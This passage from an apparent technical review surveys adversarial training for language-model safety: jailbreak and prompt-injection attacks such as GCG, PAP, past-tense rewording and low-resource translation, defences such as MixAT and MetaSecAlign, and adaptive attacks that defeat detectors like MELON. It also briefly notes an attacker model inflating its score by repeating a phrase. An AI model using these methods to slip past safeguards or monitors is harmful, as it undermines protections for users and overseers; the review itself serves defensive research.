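Whether robustness is worth these costs depends on which attacks it covers. *MixAT* (Dékány, Balauca and colleagues, 2025) used 40 harmful requests to test R2D2, a model trained on GCG's suffixes. GCG didn't succeed on any of them, but PAP, in which a language model rewrites the request using persuasion techniques, succeeded on 65%. A model trained only on PAP's rewrites had the opposite weakness, with PAP succeeding on 2.5% of requests and GCG on 55%. Both are standard attacks, and neither was adapted to the defence.

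### Two sources of error

Hu and colleagues attribute such failures to two separate errors. A search error occurs when the training attack misses the worst perturbation near a training prompt. A coverage error occurs when the training prompts leave out kinds of prompt that people actually write. Let q be the distribution of real prompts, x₁ to xₙ the training prompts, m(x) the highest loss that any perturbation in Δ can cause at x, and δ̂ᵢ the perturbation that the search finds for xᵢ. The gap between the real risk and the loss measured in training is then

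$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[m(x)]-\frac1n\sum_i L(x_i+\hat\delta_i)=\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}[m(x)]-\frac1n\sum_i m(x_i)}_{\text{coverage error}}+\underbrace{\frac1n\sum_i\big(m(x_i)-L(x_i+\hat\delta_i)\big)}_{\text{search error}}$$

Suppose that half of the real prompts for some harmful request are commands, 30% are questions about the past and 20% are set in a story. The worst-case losses for the three forms are 0.2, 2.0 and 3.0, so the real risk, their weighted average, is 1.3. If training uses only commands and its search finds a loss of 0.1, the gap between that loss and the real risk is 1.2. The search error accounts for 0.1 of the gap and the coverage error for 1.1, so a perfect search would close only a twelfth of it.

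Catastrophic overfitting is a search error in which a one-step attack stops finding failures that a ten-step attack still finds. R2D2's weakness against PAP is mainly a coverage error, because even a better suffix search would not change the wording of the request.

### Optimised suffixes and reworded requests

Hu and colleagues observe that a GCG suffix exploits the weights of one model and seldom works on another. A natural rewording often works on many models because similar text tends to precede harmful answers in the data that most models learn from. This may explain why adversarial training stops suffixes more easily than rewordings. Training changes the weights, which can disable an old suffix but doesn't change which rewordings sound natural. A suffix also leaves the harmful request intact, so a model can learn to refuse by recognising either the request or the strange string after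 it, while a rewording may remove both cues.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, used GPT-3.5 Turbo to reword 100 harmful requests as questions about the past, with up to 20 versions of each. R2D2 gave harmful answers to 23% of the direct requests and 98% of the reworded ones when GPT-4 was the judge, and to 21% and 56% when Llama 3 70B was the judge. The extra attempts explain part of the increase, but probably not most of it. On GPT-4o, which did not have R2D2's training, the success rate rose from 1% for direct requests to 57% with one rewording and 88% with twenty.

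Developers can correct a coverage error of this kind once they know about it. Andriushchenko and Flammarion fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 requests and tested it on the other 50. When these refusals made up 2% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 24%, and refusals of harmless requests on similar topics rose from 3% to 6%. At 5%, the attack never succeeded, but the model refused 22% of the harmless requests.

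Translation changes the wording even more. The review *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which translating harmful requests into languages with little training data had a 79% success rate against GPT-4, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (2026) reports that plain translation has since become less reliable as an attack, partly because machine translation into some languages is poor.

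The underlying weakness seems to persist in some languages. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) measured the signal in models' hidden states that accompanies refusals in English. For most combinations of language and model, harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili kept less than 10% of that signal. Andriushchenko and Flammarion had expected refusals to carry over between languages better than between tenses, because models represent the same concept similarly in different languages. These measurements suggest that a model can represent the concept without connecting it to refusal.

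Adversarial training can also weaken refusals in languages it doesn't cover. After Markasserithodi and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on rewritten requests, the model refused 77% of translated requests from one test set, down from 92%. The average harmfulness score on that set rose from 0.040 to 0.115, which is still low. On a second test set, the score fell slightly.

### Sampling prompts from a harmful answer

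Hu and colleagues designed distributional adversarial training to reduce both errors. The method needs varied, natural prompts that could lead to a harmful answer. To generate them, the researchers use LLaDA, a diffusion language model that learns to fill in masked words anywhere in a text. LLaDA can hold a harmful answer fixed and fill in a prompt before it, whereas an ordinary chat model predicts an answer from a prompt.

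The method starts with 100 harmful requests from HarmBench's training set and an answer that complies with each. It samples 1,000 prompts for each answer, runs them on the model to be protected, and uses a judging model to score the results. For each request, it keeps the 16 prompts that produce the most harmful answers. Continuous adversarial training then perturbs the embeddings of these 1,600 prompts, which addresses the search error.

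The table gives attack success rates on Llama 3 8B for 100 requests from a different collection, JailbreakBench. Best-of-N tries 1,000 randomly scrambled versions of a request, and the diffusion attack uses prompts sampled the same way as the training prompts. Among the defences, circuit breakers disrupt the internal states that lead to harmful answers, and MixAT with GCG trains on persuasive rewrites, suffixes and embedding perturbations.

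| Training | GCG, % | PAIR, % | Best-of-N, % | Direct, % | Diffusion prompts, % | Any attack, % | XSTest compliance, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 39 | 30 | 99 | 33 | 98 | 100 | 66.0 |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 | 46.4 |
| Latent adversarial training | 9 | 15 | 0 | 1 | 94 | 94 | 44.4 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 56 | 13 | 92 | 94 | 67.2 |
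| MixAT with GCG | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 77 | 77 | 45.6 |
| Diffusion prompts, no perturbations | 20 | 13 | 88 | 4 | 23 | 88 | 53.6 |
| Distributional adversarial training | 8 | 8 | 0 | 2 | 32 | 36 | 46.4 |

(Circuit breakers trained on XSTest data, so their compliance rate isn't comparable.)

Continuous adversarial training and training on unperturbed diffusion prompts have nearly opposite weaknesses. After continuous adversarial training alone, scrambled text never succeeds, but natural prompts succeed on 88% of requests. After training on diffusion prompts alone, scrambled text succeeds on 88% of requests and natural prompts on 23%. Each method leaves 88% of requests open to at least one attack. Combining them reduces this to 36% without lowering compliance below that of continuous adversarial training.

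Distributional adversarial training's advantage over MixAT comes almost entirely from the diffusion attack. The other four attacks succeed 1% to 4% of the time against models trained with MixAT, and 0% to 8% of the time against models trained with distributional adversarial training. The diffusion attack uses the same kind of generator as the training, although the requests differ. The past-tense and translated requests that motivated the method would be a more independent test, but the experiments don't include them.

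Some evidence suggests that the diffusion prompts exploit more than a peculiarity of the generator. Prompts found by attacking Llama 3 8B worked on five other models more often than GCG's suffixes or scrambled requests did. They were also more varied, with an average cosine similarity of 0.18 between their sentence embeddings.

On Qwen2.5 14B, at least one attack succeeded on 18% of requests after distributional adversarial training, 75% after MixAT with GCG and 93% after continuous adversarial training. But the distributional run used 40 attack steps and the continuous run used 20, so the extra steps may explain some of the difference between those two.

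Further runs on Llama 3 8B support the emphasis on coverage. Training on 16 sampled prompts per request instead of one cut the diffusion attack's success rate from 54% to 22%. At equal compliance, the attack succeeded on 22% of requests after training on the 16 most effective prompts and on 61% after training on the 16 least effective, which was worse than the 54% for a single effective prompt. This is evidence for selecting hard prompts, but it compares only the two extremes of a pool of 1,000. A comparison with 16 random prompts would show how much selection adds to ordinary sampling.

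### How faithful the generator must be

Hu and colleagues also prove a bound on the error that an imperfect generator introduces. Let M be the largest absolute value of the loss, and let ε be the average total variation distance between the real and the generated prompts for a harmful answer. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. The bound is

$$|R_{\text{real}}-R_{\text{generated}}|\le 2M\varepsilon$$

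where each R is the average worst-case loss over the prompts in question.

In the earlier example, real prompts were 50% commands, 30% questions about the past and 20% stories. Suppose the generator produces 60% commands, 10% questions about the past and 30% stories. The differences are 10, 20 and 10 percentage points, so ε is 0.2. If training clips the loss to between −5 and 5, the bound is 2.

A model can reach this limit. If its loss is −5 on commands and stories and 5 on questions about the past, its average loss is −4 on the generated prompts and −2 on the real ones. The error is largest when the model fails on exactly the prompts that the generator produces too rarely, which are also the ones that training corrects least.

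The bound depends on ε, which Hu and colleagues assume to be small but don't measure. Measuring it would require knowing how often people write each prompt that could lead to a given harmful answer. LLaDA may, for example, rarely produce prompts in languages that were scarce in its training data.

The theorem supports unfiltered sampling, but the best experimental results came from filtered prompts. Even if LLaDA matched real prompts perfectly, keeping only the top 1.6% of its samples would put the filtered prompts at a distance of about 0.98 from the real ones. With M = 5, the bound on the difference between their averages would be 9.8, but averages between −5 and 5 can differ by at most 10.

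A small ε offers little protection against a determined attacker, because the risk R is an average over prompts, weighted by how common they are. If the generator never produces a form that makes up 1% of real prompts but otherwise matches them, ε is 0.01 and the bound is only 0.1, yet an attacker who finds that form can use it every time.

### Word swaps and inserted content

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested transfer between attacks on models that score texts. Such models include retrievers, which find passages relevant to a search query; rerankers, which sort those passages; and reward models, which rate chatbot answers. A successful attack is easier to define for these models than for harmful output, because an irrelevant passage should never outrank a relevant one, and adding an unrelated sentence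 should never raise a text's score.

The researchers trained each type of model separately against each of several attacks. They measured how many gradient-guided token swaps an attacker needed to push a bad text to the top, counting failed attacks as 512 swaps. They also measured how often inserting an unrelated sentence into a good text raised its score. The table shows results at medium training strength.

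| Training attack | Reranker: swaps needed | Reranker: insertion success, % | Reward model: swaps needed | Reward model: insertion success, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 21.1 | 94 | 2.33 |
| Character and word edits | 106 | 23.0 | 176 | 1.79 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 178 | 21.8 | 258 | 2.04 |
| Embedding perturbations | 76 | 20.1 | 123 | 1.99 |
| Inserted content | 52 | 0.2 | 142 | 0.03 |
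| All four | 151 | 0.3 | 272 | 0.03 |

Training the reranker on token swaps almost tripled the number of swaps an attacker needed, but insertions worked slightly more often than before. Training it on insertions nearly eliminated its weakness to them but made swaps slightly easier. A swap replaces an existing word, while an insertion adds words and leaves the original ones in place, so a model can learn to ignore one kind of change and remain sensitive to the other.

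Training against one attack sometimes helped against another. For the reward model, insertion training protected against swaps better than training on embedding perturbations did. For the retriever, stronger training on embedding perturbations was associated with fewer successful insertions. The rank correlation was −0.58, which measures the consistency of the trend rather than its size. At medium strength, this training reduced insertion success only from 31.2% to 28.2%, while insertion training reduced it to 10.2%.

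Training on all four attacks gave the broadest protection and hardly changed performance on ordinary texts. However, an attack that used a masked language model to propose plausible replacement words still succeeded against the combined reward model in 97.0% of cases, compared with 99.3% without adversarial training. The training did increase the number of swaps the attack needed, from 49 to 83.

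### Does wider coverage remove the gap?

Dékány and colleagues combine rewording and embedding perturbations in a single attack. Their method, MixAT, uses the perturbation set

$$\Delta_{\text{mix}}(x)=\{x'+\delta:\;x'\in R(x),\;\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le\epsilon\}$$

where R(x) contains PAP's rewrites of the request x, produced with 40 persuasion strategies. In half the batches, the gradient search starts from a rewrite instead of the original request. The continuous attack then explores a region that small perturbations of the original would not reach.

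The table gives success rates on 40 requests against versions of Zephyr 7B. Under "Any attack", a request counts as broken if at least one of seven attacks succeeds. Each request accounts for 2.5 percentage points, so small differences mean little.

| Training | PAP, % | PAIR, % | GCG, % | Human-written jailbreaks, % | Any attack, % | XSTest compliance, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2 | 65 | 7.5 | 0 | 45 | 77.5 | 33.6 |
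| Continuous adversarial training | 40 | 42.5 | 5 | 5 | 70 | 50.8 |
| PAP rewrites only | 2.5 | 15 | 55 | 57.5 | 77.5 | 94.0 |
| Rewrites and perturbations in separate batches | 2.5 | 15 | 10 | 2.5 | 22.5 | 47.2 |
| MixAT | 0 | 0 | 12.5 | 5 | 15 | 74.0 |
| MixAT with GCG | 0 | 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 56.4 |

Using both kinds of attack made by far the largest difference. Applying the perturbations to the rewrites lowered the combined success rate further, by three requests, and left the model much more willing to answer harmless prompts. Adding GCG suffixes to a tenth of the training data reduced GCG's success rate from 12.5% to 2.5%, but training took nearly eight times as long on the same hardware.

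Results for attacks with the same name vary somewhat between studies. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded more often against R2D2 than against continuous adversarial training, the reverse of the order in this table. The PAIR column is therefore weak evidence about which of those two methods is better.

Models trained with MixAT had low attack success rates until they were tested with a new kind of attack. For Llama 3 8B trained with MixAT and GCG, Dékány and colleagues reported that at least one attack succeeded on 15% of requests. Hu and colleagues tested the released model with their own set of attacks, and at least one succeeded on 77%. For Qwen2.5 14B, the two figures were 5% and 75%. The studies used different requests and evaluation procedures, but GCG and PAIR still succeeded on only 2% to 5% of requests in the later tests. Most of the increase came from the new attack's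 diffusion prompts.

In these tests, training on a wider range of attacks protected models against those attacks and some related ones, but left them highly vulnerable to another kind of prompt. Hu and colleagues suggest that MixAT failed because it trains on attacks fitted to a particular model, such as GCG. That can't be the whole explanation, because most of MixAT's attack prompts are PAP rewrites in natural language. PAP's 40 persuasion strategies may produce less variety than a generator whose prompts only have to lead up to the harmful answer.

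### What successful transfer shows

Markasserithodi and colleagues tested how the choice of training attack affects transfer. They trained one defence on prompts rewritten by an attacker model that had seen no examples of jailbreaks, and another in the same way on prompts from PAIR. Across five kinds of attack, the average harmfulness score fell by 43.2% with the first defence but by only 28.6% with the PAIR-trained one, even though PAIR was one of the five. The PAIR-trained model resisted PAIR well but did worse on the attacks that differed most from PAIR.

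They conclude that an attacker without templates discovers framings that many jailbreaks share. The individual results fit this explanation. Harmfulness fell by about half to three quarters under AutoDAN, which evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm, and by about half under PAP. These attacks use different algorithms, but the model may process their prompts similarly. The smaller reduction under PAIR, 20% to 28%, and the mixed results under translation show that the overlap between attacks is limited.

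The same distinction applies to Howe and colleagues' finding that training on GCG protected against BEAST, since both attacks append a suffix. Several suffix searches with different names may amount to one test, so evaluators can learn more from transfer if they group attacks by what they change in the prompt and leave a whole group out of training.

*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much broader transfer from a defence that selects a few of a model's attention heads and rescales them. After training on plain harmful requests alone, the model rejected 96.4% of attacks on average, compared with 96.6% after training on plain requests, human-written jailbreaks and GCG suffixes together. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. Rescaling a few heads may leave too little freedom to memorise the features of one attack, so the training may mostly strengthen the model's existing refusal mechanism.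 If so, the defence would transfer to any prompt that activates this mechanism, but not to prompts that don't, such as harmful requests in Twi. The average rejection rate can also be high even if one attack usually succeeds.

### Why a schedule cannot supply missing attacks

A schedule that adds search steps or enlarges the radius strengthens the attack around prompts already in the training data. In the numerical example, it could remove the search error of 0.1 but would leave most or all of the coverage error of 1.1. Reordering or reweighting the prompts has the same limit, because no rule can give weight to a prompt that isn't in the data. This is consistent with experiments by Fu and colleagues, in which longer training suffixes didn't steadily improve robustness against PAIR.

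Enlarging Δ to include the missing prompts can turn part of the coverage error into a search error without removing it. Hu and colleagues set no practical limit on the size of the embedding perturbations in their continuous adversarial training, so Δ contained every prompt with the same number of tokens as the original, including many rewordings. Diffusion prompts still succeeded on 88% of requests. The search took only 20 gradient steps from each request, and it evidently didn't reach the relevant rewordings or anything similar enough to protect against them.

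A schedule could instead vary the kinds of attack, but a developer would first have to find those kinds and then balance them. When Dékány and colleagues used few rewrites, the model was less robust to PAP. With too many, it could become less robust to plain harmful requests, because training included too few of them. The attacks also need to be updated as the model changes during training. Generating all of MixAT's attacks against the original model, instead of the model as it was being trained, raised the share of requests for which at least one attack succeeded from 12.5% to 25% on Zephyr 7B and from 25% to 52.5% on Llama 3 8B.

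## Attackers who adapt to the defence

Regenerating attacks during training keeps them up to date only until training ends. The developer then releases a model with fixed weights, and attackers can use their knowledge of those weights, or at least of the training method, to search for failures.

The order of moves matters even when the available models and attacks stay the same. Suppose a developer can release model A or model B, and attackers have two kinds of attack with these made-up success rates:

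| | Suffix attack | Rewording attack |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 5% | 60% |
| Model B | 50% | 10% |

If the developer knows which attack is coming, model A handles suffixes and model B handles rewordings, so the success rate never exceeds 10%. If the developer has to commit first, the attacker uses rewordings against model A or suffixes against model B and succeeds at least 50% of the time. In general,

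$$\max_{a}\min_{d}S(d,a)\;\le\;\min_{d}\max_{a}S(d,a)$$

where S(d, a) is the success rate of attack a against defence d. A test on published jailbreaks resembles the left side, because the developer could see the attacks before training. A released model faces the right side.

In 2018, Athalye and colleagues examined nine recent defences for image classifiers and found that seven relied on a form of gradient masking. Attacks designed around the masking broke six of them completely and one partly, while adversarial training with projected gradient descent held up. Two years later, Tramèr and colleagues got past all 13 defences they studied, although the developers of most had tried adaptive attacks themselves. The rescaled attack that removed the apparent gain from geometry-aware reweighting was also an adaptive attack.

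### Twelve defences for language models

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, published in October 2025, Nasr and colleagues applied this approach to 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks all repeat the same loop: propose an attack, score the model's response, keep the best attempts and use them to improve the next proposals. They ran the loop in four ways:

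- Gradient-based search used GCG, and only against one defence, because the researchers consider such searches unreliable on text.
- Reinforcement learning trained a language model to write attacks. For each test example, it held 32 sessions of five attempts, and saw the target's response and a score after each attempt. It was also given the method section of the paper describing the defence.
- Evolutionary search used Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model, to rewrite a pool of earlier attempts, guided by the target's responses and a critic model's scores. It could query the target up to 800 times per scenario.
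- Human attackers took part in an online competition with more than 500 participants, 40 challenges and $20,000 in prizes.

These methods need different levels of access to the target model. GCG requires gradients. The reinforcement-learning attacks used the probabilities that the target assigned to a chosen answer, so they could not have been run through an ordinary chat window. The evolutionary search worked mainly from the target's visible behaviour, and also used a detector's confidence score where the defence included one.

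For each defence, the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work. The table gives the results of the automated attacks.

| Kind of defence | Defences | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions or markers in the prompt | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Further training of the model | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100%, 100% and 96% |
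| A separate model that detects attacks | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor, PIGuard | 90% to 94% for the first three with Gemini 2.5 Pro, 71% for PIGuard |
| A check that the attacker isn't supposed to know | Data Sentinel, MELON | Data Sentinel bypassed in every case, 95% for MELON |

An attack can succeed more often when it uses knowledge of how the defence works. The defence MELON runs an agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a request for a summary. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, MELON flags the action as coming from a planted instruction. Against Llama 3.3 70B with this defence, the search succeeded 76% of the time without a description of how MELON works, and 95% of the time with a full description.

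People were still the strongest attackers. In each of 29 scenarios that both the search and the competition covered, at least one participant succeeded, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the participants, because many people worked on each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

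### The three trained defences

Circuit Breakers failed on every request in the HarmBench test when the attacker used reinforcement learning. Of the three defences, it is the least like adversarial training in the strict sense. Its developers trained on harmful requests and answers to change how the model represents them, but did not search for prompts that made the current model fail.

StruQ protects against prompt injection by separating the user's instructions from the data the model reads. Its developers fine-tuned the model on examples with planted instructions that it had to ignore. Nasr and colleagues used StruQ's original test, in which an attack succeeds if the model produces a fixed phrase instead of doing the user's task. Their trained attacker succeeded in every case, usually with text that imitated instructions from the system. An early version of this attacker inflated its score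 by repeating the phrase many times, which shows why the researchers checked successes by hand.

MetaSecAlign is a version of Llama 3.3 70B trained on preference pairs to follow the user and ignore injected instructions. Its developers reported an attack success rate of 2% on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent uses tools such as email and chat while reading data that may contain injections. On 80 AgentDojo scenarios, evolutionary search raised the rate to 96%. The injections used in training came from templates and didn't involve tool use, so the test differed from training in its setting as well as its attack method.

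StruQ and MetaSecAlign train on inputs designed to cause failures, but the attacks come mostly from fixed recipes. Unlike R2D2 and continuous adversarial training, none of the three defences repeatedly searches for the worst perturbation against the current weights. Nasr and colleagues argue that only optimising perturbations inside the training loop has produced meaningful robustness, and only to the kinds of attack included in that loop.

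Data Sentinel has been classified as a secret-knowledge defence, but it is also trained adversarially. It asks a detector model to repeat a secret key while reading untrusted data, and flags the data if the detector fails. Its developers fine-tuned the detector with a min-max objective to make it sensitive to adaptive injections. The reinforcement-learning attacker still got past it every time, by redefining the task in terms that the detector didn't flag. Training with an inner maximisation therefore doesn't guarantee robustness to attacks outside its perturbation set.

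### What training adds to the cost of an attack

The three trained defences can't be ranked from these results, because attacks on them had different goals. An attack on Circuit Breakers succeeded if it produced harmful content, an attack on StruQ if it produced a fixed phrase, and an attack on MetaSecAlign if it made an agent take an unauthorised action. The attackers and their budgets also differed, so the 96% for MetaSecAlign isn't evidence that it is stronger than the other two.

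Training may still have made a difference to the attacker even when the final success rate is high. Nasr and colleagues ran the same search on MetaSecAlign and on Llama 3.3 70B, the model it was trained from, which allows a direct comparison. They repeated the comparison with external defences added to both models.

| External defence | Success, Llama → MetaSecAlign | Median queries, Llama → MetaSecAlign |
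|---|---|---|
| None | 100% → 96% | 14 → 37 |
| Spotlighting | 99% → 99% | 14 → 37 |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 100% → 99% | 17 → 37 |
| Protect AI | 94% → 94% | 22 → 61 |
| PIGuard | 61% → 64% | 45 → 93 |
| PromptGuard | 99% → 95% | 22 → 53.5 |
| Model Armor | 82% → 82% | 22 → 70 |
| MELON | 95% → 84% | 13 → 77 |

In every row, the search needed at least twice as many queries to get its first success against the trained model. Success rates barely changed except with MELON, where they fell by 11 points. All eight rows use the same two models, so they aren't independent confirmations. Nasr and colleagues describe MetaSecAlign as giving essentially no protection against adaptive attackers. That fairly describes the final success rate, but the query counts suggest that the training slowed the search, much as adversarial training increased the effort needed to attack Howe and colleagues' classifiers.

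Whether that delay matters depends on where the attacker searches. MetaSecAlign's weights are public, so an attacker can easily make 37 queries on a private copy. On a monitored service, each attempt might reveal the attacker. If every attempt had a 2% chance of detection, an attacker would get through 14 attempts unnoticed 75% of the time and through 37 attempts 47% of the time.

These medians leave out scenarios in which the search never succeeded. That hardly affects the comparison without external defences, but elsewhere it can badly understate how many queries an attack needs. The median for GPT-5 Mini with Spotlighting is 73.5 queries, but the search succeeded in only 47% of scenarios. Including the failures would put the median above the 800-query limit.

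The evolutionary search made few queries by the field's standards. GCG's usual run makes over 300 times as many as the limit here allowed, and most of the evolutionary searches stopped improving after 100 to 200 queries. An unrealistically large number of queries therefore doesn't explain MetaSecAlign's failure. For Circuit Breakers and StruQ, the study doesn't give query counts with and without the defence, so it's unclear whether training slowed the attacker.

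### Training against an attacker that learns

A defender trained against fixed attacks may be unprepared for new ones. One remedy is to let the attacker learn during training as well. But the two models may adapt specifically to each other, leaving the defender able to resist that attacker but still easy for a different one to break.

One way to check is to freeze the final defender π and train a new attacker against it. Let S(ρ, π) be the success rate of attacker ρ, and ρ_T the attacker left at the end of training. The quantity of interest is

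$$\max_{\rho}S(\rho,\pi)-S(\rho_T,\pi)$$

If ρ_T succeeds 10% of the time and a newly trained attacker succeeds 60% of the time, the gap is at least 50 percentage points. It could be larger, because a stronger attacker may exist.

#### AdvGame

*Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (Paulus, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) introduced AdvGame, which trains two separate language models, an attacker and a defender, at the same time. The attacker receives a harmful or harmless request and writes two new versions of it. The defender answers each version twice. A judging model compares the answers in pairs, and the attacker and defender both learn from the preferred and rejected texts through a form of DPO.

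The attacker rewrites requests to try to make the defender comply with harmful ones and deflect harmless ones. The defender learns to resist both, so training discourages over-refusal as well as harmful answers. A separate check rejects rewrites that change the request's meaning.

Paulus and colleagues reward the attacker only when the defender gives the wrong kind of answer, so the attacker's and defender's objectives aren't exact opposites. If the attacker were rewarded for every bad answer, it could win by making the defender produce gibberish, which is neither helpful nor a good refusal.

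The trained models were tested against several attacks. TAP, like PAIR, uses a language model to rewrite requests, but it explores several branches and drops the weak ones. DAN is a fixed set of jailbreaks written by people. The table gives rates before and after training.

| Test | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| PAIR success | 45.0% → 7.2% | 42.5% → 9.1% |
| TAP success | 48.8% → 10.0% | 49.0% → 12.8% |
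| GCG success | 61.6% → 25.3% | 42.8% → 24.4% |
| AdvGame's attacker, ten attempts | 55.6% → 11.3% | 34.4% → 9.7% |
| DAN success | 36.3% → 10.3% | 49.3% → 42.0% |
| Harmless jailbreak-like prompts answered | 100.0% → 94.4% | 98.8% → 69.9% |

PAIR, TAP and GCG searched for prompts against the trained model, so they test the defence better than replaying old prompts does. The smaller reduction under GCG is unsurprising because AdvGame trains only on natural language. The DAN result for Llama is more worrying because those jailbreaks are readable text and were public before training began, yet they still worked 42% of the time. Latent adversarial training and Circuit Breakers, applied to the similar Llama 3 8B, reduced the same rate to 1% or less. Paulus and colleagues attribute Llama's loss of helpfulness on harmless jailbreak-like prompts to the limited range of the attacker it trained against.

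Letting the attacker learn helped less than some other parts of the method. When Paulus and colleagues trained Qwen against an attacker that learned only the required output format, attacks from WildJailbreak succeeded 16.6% of the time, compared with 8.5% for the full method. On HarmBench, the rates were closer, at 5.1% and 4.7%. Scoring answers separately instead of comparing them in pairs raised the WildJailbreak rate to 30.8%. Generating training text with the latest weights, instead of a running average of past weights, raised it to 49.5%.

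They also prove that an idealised version of the game has a unique equilibrium, where neither model can improve its own objective by changing alone. If training had reached this equilibrium, a new attacker with the same objective could do no better than the existing one. They tested the defender against the attacker saved at the same training step, but report no result for a new attacker trained against the final defender. The experiments therefore don't establish how close training came to the equilibrium it aims for.

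#### Active Attacks

*Active Attacks* (Yun, St-Charles and colleagues, 2025) alternates between training the attacker and training the defender instead of training both at once. The method addresses a common failure of learned attackers, which find one kind of successful prompt and then keep producing variations on it.

Their attacker writes its own harmful prompts and learns to sample them in proportion to

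$$p_{\text{ref}}(x)\,\exp\big(r(x)/\beta\big)$$

where p_ref is the language model from which the attacker started, and r is the average probability, according to a safety classifier, that the target's response to prompt x is harmful. The constant β controls how strongly the attacker favours high rewards.

Suppose two kinds of prompt are equally common under p_ref, with rewards of 0.9 and 0.5, and β is 0.1. The attacker should produce the first kind 55 times as often as the second. After several thousand samples, it may have learned little about anything else. If the target then learns to refuse the first kind, and the reward for it falls to 0.1, the attacker should produce the second kind 55 times as often as the first. Periodically training the target therefore pushes the attacker towards prompts it had rarely produced.

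At regular intervals, Yun and colleagues fine-tune the target to refuse the successful prompts found so far. They also reset the attacker to its original weights and clear its memory of earlier attempts, so that earlier attack patterns don't carry over. The process moves from easily found failures to harder ones without anyone ranking the prompts in advance. It runs for five rounds by default, after which the variety of prompts stops increasing. The final safety training uses the prompts from all rounds.

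On four target models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the trained models resisted an average of 99.7% of attack prompts from the compared methods, versus 91.0% when the same attacker trained against an unchanging target. Prompts from Active Attacks succeeded 31.28% of the time against a model trained on the standard attacker's prompts, while the standard attacker's prompts succeeded 0.07% of the time against a model trained on prompts from Active Attacks. This 31-point difference is easier to interpret than the ratio of more than 400 that Yun and colleagues emphasise, because the ratio depends heavily on the tiny second rate. The extra fine-tuning added about 6% to training time.

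This is good evidence that changing the target during the search produces more varied training prompts. It is weaker evidence about robustness, because the final tests reuse prompts from the competing methods, whose attackers had not trained against the final model. The method already resets its attacker after each update, so one more round against the final target would have tested robustness to an attacker trained on it. The comparison also changes both the target's updates and the attacker's resets, so it can't show how much of the gain comes from the easy-to-hard progression.

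#### ACE-Safety

Li, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Attack-Defense Co-Evolution for LLM Safety Alignment*, built a more explicit curriculum. Their system, ACE-Safety, gives the attacker a set of rewriting strategies and uses a tree search to combine them. At each step, the search favours strategies that have worked well or have rarely been tried. Because a chat model's answers vary between attempts, the attacker writes several versions for each step, and a judge scores every answer for harmfulness.

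Both models train on the successful branches with reinforcement learning. The attacker earns more for answers that are harmful and relevant to the original request. The defender earns more for answers that are harmless and offer responsible guidance. Over four rounds, the training data combines three sources:

- Normal examples come from the current attacker against the current defender.
- Asymmetric examples come from the current attacker against the previous, weaker defender, which yields more successful attacks to learn from.
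- Hard examples are attacks from the previous round that still succeed after the defender has trained on them.

Across four chat models, the average success rate of the GCG, PAIR and TAP attacks fell from 65.1% to 8.8%, compared with 12.4% under Circuit Breakers, 21.7% under latent adversarial training and 22.4% under continuous adversarial training. Over-refusal on XSTest rose by less than two points on each of the three models for which Li and colleagues report it.

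Li and colleagues also attacked the trained models with their own tree search, using strategies from outside the training set. The search succeeded on 18.2% of requests for Vicuna 7B, 10.8% for Llama 3 8B and 16.1% for Mistral 7B. These rates are higher than for the three standard attacks on the same models, so the standard attacks understated the remaining risk. The rates for the untrained Llama and Mistral models, 84.7% and 92.3%, are identical to those reported elsewhere for the search with its ordinary strategies. If Li and colleagues reused those figures as the baseline, the before-and-after comparison isn't exact.

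None of these tests involves training a new attacker from its starting weights against the final defender. The evidence for the curriculum is also indirect. Removing either the asymmetric or the hard examples weakened the defence, which suggests that both are useful. But removing a group changes the content of the training data as well as its difficulty, and Li and colleagues don't compare different orders of the same examples.

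#### ReSI

*ReSI* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) automates more of the developer's work. Three existing attack methods, DARWIN, JailbreakSkill and MAGIC, search for failures in the current model. An automated research system then tries different ways of training on the successful attacks. It begins with short trial runs that combine each source of attacks with each training method. It then runs full training on the most promising combinations, also adjusting the data mixture and settings such as the learning rate.

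A new model replaces the old one only if it is safer and stays within limits on over-refusal and loss of instruction-following. These limits are measured against the original model, which prevents small losses from adding up to more than the limit over several rounds. If each model were compared only with the one before it, five rounds that each lost one point could all pass a one-point limit. If no candidate passes, the process stops.

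ReSI's attacks change with the model, but the set of attack methods and the search procedure stay fixed during a run, so it is closer to repeated adversarial data collection than to a game between two learning models.

Zheng and colleagues tested four models on two familiar sets of jailbreaks and on two kinds of attack that were not used in training. One of these, X-Teaming, plans a conversation over several turns and adjusts the plan in response to the target's answers. Its average success rate fell from 86.0% to 31.5%, with individual models between 17.0% and 43.4%. ReSI tries many recipes and keeps the one with the best validation score, so that score is likely to be partly luck. The large drop in X-Teaming's success rate is less exposed to this selection effect.

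X-Teaming adjusts its prompts to the model during the attack, but neither it nor the other three safety tests use an attacker trained against the final weights. ReSI shows that repeated rounds can improve robustness to an unfamiliar attack, but it doesn't show how quickly an attacker could recover by studying the final model.

### Evidence from AI laboratories

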